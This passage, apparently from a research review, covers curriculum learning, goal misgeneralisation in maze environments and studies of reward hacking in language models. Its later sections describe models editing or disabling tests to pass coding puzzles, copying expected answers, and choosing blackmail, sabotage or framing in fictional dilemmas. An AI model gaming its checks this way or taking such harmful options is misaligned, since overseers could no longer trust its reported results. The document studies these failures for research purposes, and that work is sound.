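The way a comparison counts compute can favour or disadvantage a curriculum method. The quadruped benchmark counted the steps that replay methods used to score tasks towards their budget. On Go1, this left ACCEL with 786 million of its billion steps for training, while uniform randomisation trained on all of them. The benchmark did not count the steps of PAIRED's second student, so PAIRED simulated twice as many steps as the other methods. Rutherford and colleagues gave methods equal computing time in single-robot JaxNav and XLand-MiniGrid, but equal numbers of training updates in four-robot JaxNav. In the four-robot experiment, a run of Sampling for Learnability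 took about 25 hours on one type of processor and a run of ACCEL about 18, so some of Sampling for Learnability's lead might disappear with equal time.

With few seeds, even a large difference may be noise. On Go1's random levels, replay with learnability had a standard deviation of 8.2 points across five seeds. If two methods both varied this much, their means would have to differ by about 12 points to be significant at the usual 5 percent level. Many differences between adaptive methods are smaller.

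Differences in tuning are harder to see in the final results. Rutherford and colleagues first tuned the learning algorithm for domain randomisation, then used the same settings for every method. This gives domain randomisation, the simple baseline, a fair chance, which it may not get when researchers tune mainly for their own method. For JaxNav, they then used 60 runs to tune Sampling for Learnability, 90 for replay and 270 for ACCEL, so too little tuning is unlikely to explain why the older methods failed there. In XLand-MiniGrid, they chose each curriculum's settings using a single seed, which makes it easier to choose a setting that did well by luck.

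The choice of test set alone can determine which method performs best, as it did in Minigrid and on Barkour. Gilewicz and colleagues recommend reporting results on both random levels and held-out terrain for any new curriculum.

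## How the training distribution affects which goal is learned

A student that does badly on new levels may lack skill, or it may be skilled but pursue the wrong goal. Suppose a mouse trains in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. It learns to get to the corner quickly and earns full reward. If someone then moves the cheese, the mouse may run straight to the empty corner and stay there. It can still find its way around a maze, but it behaves as if its goal were to reach the corner.

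This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains capable in new situations but pursues an unintended goal. It can happen even when the reward is correct. The mouse was never rewarded for reaching an empty corner, but it trained on too few mazes where going to the corner reduced its reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies how common such mazes must be in training, and whether a teacher that looks for high-regret mazes can make up for a shortage of them.

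### Levels that separate two goals

The corner is a proxy goal, meaning an unintended goal that leads to much the same behaviour as the true one in most training levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues classify levels by whether following the proxy can cost the agent anything:

- **Non-distinguishing level.** Every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal.
- **C-distinguishing level.** At least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal gets a true return more than C below the best possible.

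A maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing, because the shortest route to the corner is also the shortest route to the cheese. If the cheese is on the far side of the maze, the maze is distinguishing, because a mouse can go to the corner, wait there until time runs out and miss the whole reward. But if walls seal off the cheese there, every policy earns nothing and the maze is non-distinguishing.

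The words "at least one" matter when walls seal off the corner instead. No policy can then reach the proxy goal, so all policies are equally good at it, including one that happens to find the cheese. The maze counts as distinguishing, but it won't necessarily expose a mouse that prefers corners.

### What average return permits and minimax regret rules out

Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1. A share α of training levels and a larger share β of deployment levels, the ones the agent meets after training, are C-distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing. Training rarely finds the exact best policy, so assume it finds some policy within a tolerance ε of the best.

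The usual objective is the average return over a fixed training distribution. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α ≤ ε, some policy meets this training standard, pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment, and loses more than βC there. Such a policy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so

training loss ≤ α × 1 ≤ ε

deployment loss > β × C

Their other theorem concerns the minimax-regret game described earlier. If a student's worst-case regret is within ε of the smallest possible, it loses at most ε in deployment, however common distinguishing levels are there:

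deployment loss ≤ worst-case regret ≤ 0 + ε

The teacher could have chosen any of the deployment levels, so the student's average regret on them can't exceed its worst-case regret. A student that can see the whole level could in principle act optimally in every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is 0.

For example, suppose distinguishing levels make up 0.1 percent of training and 90 percent of deployment, the tolerance is 0.01, and an agent that follows the proxy loses at least 0.8 on each distinguishing level.

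| Levels | Share that distinguish the goals | Average loss from following the proxy | Within the tolerance of 0.01? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed training distribution | 0.1% | At most 0.001 | Yes |
| Deployment | 90% | At least 0.72 | No |
| Levels chosen by a regret-maximising teacher | 100% | At least 0.8 | No |

Under ordinary training, the proxy-seeking policy's regret is well within the tolerance. A regret-maximising teacher would train it only on the levels where it fails, because its regret on the others is zero. On the levels where it fails, its regret is at least 80 times the tolerance.

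The theorem about average return shows only that goal misgeneralisation is possible. A policy that seeks the cheese also meets the theorem's standard, and whether training produces that policy or a misgeneralising one depends on factors the theorem leaves out, such as which is easier for the network to learn.

The minimax-regret theorem is weaker when the student can't see the whole level. A student can then meet the minimax standard and still fail ordinary levels, as with the T-shaped mazes described earlier. Abdel Sadek and colleagues add a term to their bound to allow for this, and suggest refined minimax regret as a remedy.

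They also tested a teacher that selects levels with the lowest return instead of the highest regret. In Cheese in the Corner, the first of their test environments, it usually filled about 80 percent of its buffer with mazes where the mouse couldn't reach the cheese. Its students failed even on levels where the two goals agree.

### Three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three environments, each a 13 by 13 maze with about a quarter of its cells blocked at random.

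| Environment | True goal | Proxy goal | Non-distinguishing levels | Distinguishing levels | Share of distinguishing levels that domain randomisation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
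| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

In Cheese on a Dish, touching the dish ends the attempt, so a mouse that goes there first doesn't get the cheese. In Keys and Chests, each chest uses up a key, so collecting every key makes sense when there are only three but wastes time when there are ten keys and three chests. The classification is only approximate in this environment because the best order depends on the layout.

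The researchers trained agents with domain randomisation, robust replay and ACCEL, which edits stored levels. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in the underlying generator from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, included 0 and 100 percent for comparison, and tested the agents on distinguishing levels. Every method trained for 200 million steps in the cheese environments and 400 million in Keys and Chests. Replay and ACCEL needed extra simulation to score levels, so their runs took about twice as long.

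They estimated regret as the best return on a level minus the student's current average return. In the exact version, the best return was the highest possible, found with a graph search. In the practical version, it was the highest return the student had ever had on the level.

When distinguishing levels were rare, domain randomisation produced agents that did well on ordinary levels but went to the corner or the dish in the test levels. In Keys and Chests, the agents carried more keys than they could use. These agents had kept their skills, so their low test scores resulted from goal misgeneralisation.

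Regret-based teachers usually picked distinguishing levels far more often than the generator produced them. In Cheese in the Corner, when these levels made up 1 percent of the generator's output, every regret-based method led to the right behaviour, while domain randomisation still failed. ACCEL with exact regret worked in all three environments at every share above zero. By a rough calculation from the training settings, at a share of 1 in 100,000 the generator would have given ACCEL and domain randomisation only about 16 distinguishing levels each in a whole run of a cheese environment. Domain randomisation used each level only once, but ACCEL could store them and make variations.

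Longer training partly made up for the rarity of distinguishing levels. In Cheese on a Dish, with these levels at 0.1 percent, agents trained with domain randomisation gradually stopped misgeneralising after 200 million steps. This fits the theorem, because more training should reduce the tolerance ε. At lower shares, though, agents trained with domain randomisation for 1.5 billion steps were still less reliable than agents trained with most regret-based methods for 200 million.

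None of these percentages is a general threshold. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that 2 percent was enough to prevent the problem in an earlier experiment by Langosco and colleagues, which used the platform game CoinRun.

### Where regret-based training still failed

The clearest failure was in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL with the practical regret estimate did worse than domain randomisation. The estimate depends on the student having done well on a level at least once, which seldom happens by chance when chests are scarce. An invented example shows the effect:

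| Level | Best possible return | Student's best so far | Student's current average | True regret | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 keys, 3 chests | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 keys, 10 chests | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The teacher would choose the level with many chests, although the student has more to learn from the other level. ACCEL then makes more copies of the wrong kind of level, which may be why the error hurt ACCEL more than it hurt replay.

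Learnability, which the experiments did not include, might have a similar weakness. Levels the student never solves score zero, so this method would not prioritize mazes with displaced cheese unless a corner-seeking mouse sometimes reached the cheese by accident.

The researchers tested agents in a single maze with the cheese in 122 different positions. Stronger methods produced agents that found it in more positions, but even when training mostly worked, some agents still missed it in particular ones.

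All of this assumes that the level space includes distinguishing levels that the teacher can reach, although nobody has to identify the proxy goal or label the levels in advance. When the generator produced no distinguishing levels, replay had none to select, and ACCEL also failed if its edits could change only the walls and the mouse's starting point. Even then, ACCEL prevented goal misgeneralisation if its edits could also move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests. Making the cheese's position a free parameter therefore does much to prevent the problem, and no teacher can prevent it if the designer fixes the cheese in the corner.

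### Which goal the agent picks up

When training levels fit several goals, which one the agent learns depends partly on which features of the input are easiest for the network to detect. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent's input marked the dish's position six times and the cheese's only once. When each was marked once, all the methods were fairly robust, including domain randomisation. The extra dish markings made domain randomisation much more likely to produce agents that seek the dish, but had little effect on the regret-based methods.

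Brown and Young studied this choice in maze agents trained to reach one coloured shape and, in many cases, then a second. Shape usually influenced the agents' later choices more than colour did. Goals from the first stage also persisted after the second, even when the second stage no longer rewarded them.

Their model of this process gives each feature a value, adds up the values of an object's features, and raises them during training until the current goal reaches a fixed total. Suppose the total is 1, all features are equally noticeable and all values start at 0:

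| After training on | Cross | Red | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Then black cross | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The black cross is already worth 0.50 when the second stage begins, so black gains only 0.25. Given a choice between a red and a black diamond, this agent would tend to prefer the red one, although its latest goal was black. If the two stages were swapped, it would tend to prefer the black one.

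Brown and Young's model predicted the choices of agents trained in two stages even when fitted only to agents trained in one. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order usually explained only a small part of the differences between agents. Brown and Young used one random seed per agent and only one kind of network, and the preference for shape probably reflects that kind of network.

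### Why a curriculum cannot repair a wrong reward

Regret-based training can teach the true goal only if the reward is correct on distinguishing levels. Suppose the designers want the mouse to reach the cheese, but a bug in their program pays 1 for reaching the dish and nothing for the cheese. In a maze where the two are apart, ignoring discounting:

| Student's behaviour | Programmed reward | Regret the teacher calculates | Regret by the intended goal |
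|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the cheese | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Goes to the dish | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If a student goes to the cheese, the teacher will keep giving it these mazes until it learns to go to the dish. The minimax-regret theorem still holds, but it guarantees good performance only on the programmed reward. A better teacher would instil the wrong goal more reliably, because choosing levels adds no information about what the designers wanted.

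Selecting levels for high regret could even make the problem worse. If a bug allows an unusually high return on a few levels, regret on those levels is high until the student learns to exploit the bug, so a teacher that estimates regret accurately would favour them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may well be wrong in rare cases like this.

Some rewards used to train language models have reinforced the wrong behavior. *CheatBench* (2026), a study of cheating by AI agents, describes a training run that Anthropic rolled back after agents learned to earn an honesty reward by adding excessive disclaimers.

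### Language models trained on tasks with loopholes

Experiments on language models show that training tasks can affect behaviour well outside those tasks, but they differ from the maze experiments. Most use a fixed set of tasks, so they don't test an adaptive teacher. Researchers can't compute the best possible return for honest or considerate behaviour, and often rely on another model to judge it. Language models have also already learned associations with cheating and honesty from a great deal of pretraining text, whereas a maze agent starts with none.

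The closest counterpart to the mazes is a numbers puzzle in *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026). A model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, and a test program checks the answer. The model can edit both the puzzle file and the test file, so it can also earn the reward by making the test accept anything. The researchers can still check the arithmetic exactly, so they can measure the gap between the reward and real success.

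Of eight models trained directly with reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. The researchers then fine-tuned the other models on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, roughly 1.2 percent of which cheated. After reinforcement learning, one of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheated on 96 percent of puzzles, though Llama 3.1 8B still hardly cheated. About 1 percent of cheating examples was therefore enough for Qwen to learn to cheat, whereas domain randomisation in Cheese in the Corner failed to teach the right goal with 1 percent of distinguishing levels. One likely reason is that the faulty test rewarded cheating every time it worked, so reinforcement learning could make a rare behaviour more common.

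*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) offers a simple way to predict which flaws in a grader a model will learn to exploit. Before training, it estimates how many rewarded examples of each flaw will turn up per step:

exposure = N × p × a

The number of rewards a flawed pattern can be expected to earn per training step is the number of responses per step multiplied by how often the starting model produces the pattern and how often the grader accepts it. With 256 responses per step, a pattern that the model produces 1 percent of the time and the grader accepts 20 percent of the time earns a reward about once every two steps. A pattern that the model produces once in 100,000 responses and the grader always accepts earns a reward about once every 390 steps. In four runs where the researchers blocked one pattern, predictions made before training were correct about which pattern took over in three,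 while predictions from acceptance rates alone were correct in none.

The cheating carried over to other programming problems. Khalifa and colleagues tested their models on HumanEval, a set of short coding tasks, and measured what share of the solutions that passed the visible tests did so by cheating. For Qwen3-8B, the share was 3 percent after fine-tuning and 17 percent after reinforcement learning on the puzzles. Models typically disabled the test on the puzzles, but on HumanEval they copied expected answers into their code.

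Every repair that kept the models good at the puzzle used information the faulty reward lacked. Removing the cheating examples before fine-tuning kept cheating near zero and brought real success to about 78 percent, but required an exact check of every solution. Penalising cheating during training required a way to detect it. A strict instruction not to tamper with the tests stopped the cheating but also reduced real success to zero.

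### How far the effects spread

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether learning to cheat makes a model behave badly in general. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and several loopholes. As a control, they used the same environment with the loopholes patched. They then put the models in unrelated situations, such as one where an AI trading assistant could gain influence by framing a colleague.

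The models that learned to cheat became more misaligned on these tests, while those trained on patched tasks did not. But unlike a maze agent, these models could interpret what they were doing, and the effect depended on how the instructions described the cheating. When the training prompt said that cheating was acceptable in this case, the models still cheated but scored about as well on the misalignment tests as models that had never learned to cheat.

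Jose and Stastny also tried to give the model this interpretation in advance, by training it on about 56,000 documents that presented such cheating as useful for finding flaws. The model then spoke favourably of cheating, but after reinforcement learning it became more misaligned than models not trained on the documents. The benefit of the prompt is also unsettled. Jose and Stastny cite a replication in which another group tested other models and found no benefit.

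Training a model on examples of cheating doesn't always make it misbehave more broadly. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), GPT-4o fine-tuned on examples of reward hacking scored 0 percent on the main measure of misalignment. An internal feature that the researchers associate with a "toxic persona" was more active in this model than in a comparison model, but less active than in models that had become broadly misaligned.

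Training on good conduct can also fail to carry over to other situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas in which an AI could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. It took the harmful option 22 percent of the time. The researchers generated about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI refused, but training on them lowered the rate only to 15 percent. When the responses explained the ethical reasons more fully, the rate fell to about 3 percent. But training on these near-copies of the test did not reduce misalignment in separate automated audits.

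A much smaller set of conversations, in which the model gave advice on users' own dilemmas, worked as well on the test as the best of the near-copies and gave the best overall result on an older version of the broader audit. Response quality mattered a great deal. Without a final rewrite to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the rate on the test was 19 percent. Training data unlike the test therefore also needed good responses to be useful.

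Kutasov and colleagues also varied the training environments. They took ordinary chats containing harmful requests and added descriptions of tools the model didn't need and more varied background instructions. The requests stayed the same, but the model improved somewhat faster on the dilemmas, where it does have tools. This resembles adding variety to maze levels, except that people chose these variations in advance.

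Earlier training can also determine what a model learns from the same examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents about different sets of principles, then gave both identical fine-tuning, and the models adopted different values. The fine-tuning examples were compatible with both sets of principles, so they acted much like non-distinguishing levels.

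Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested a similar combination of methods in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to follow a short constitution that included a rule against gaming evaluations, then trained it on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. The model still learned to cheat on new coding tasks, even when they continued to reward it for following the constitution in other conversations. The earlier training had a more lasting effect on tasks unlike coding, such as writing a thank-you note for a grader that counts words like "grateful". On those tasks, the model still cheated less often than the original gpt-oss-20b.
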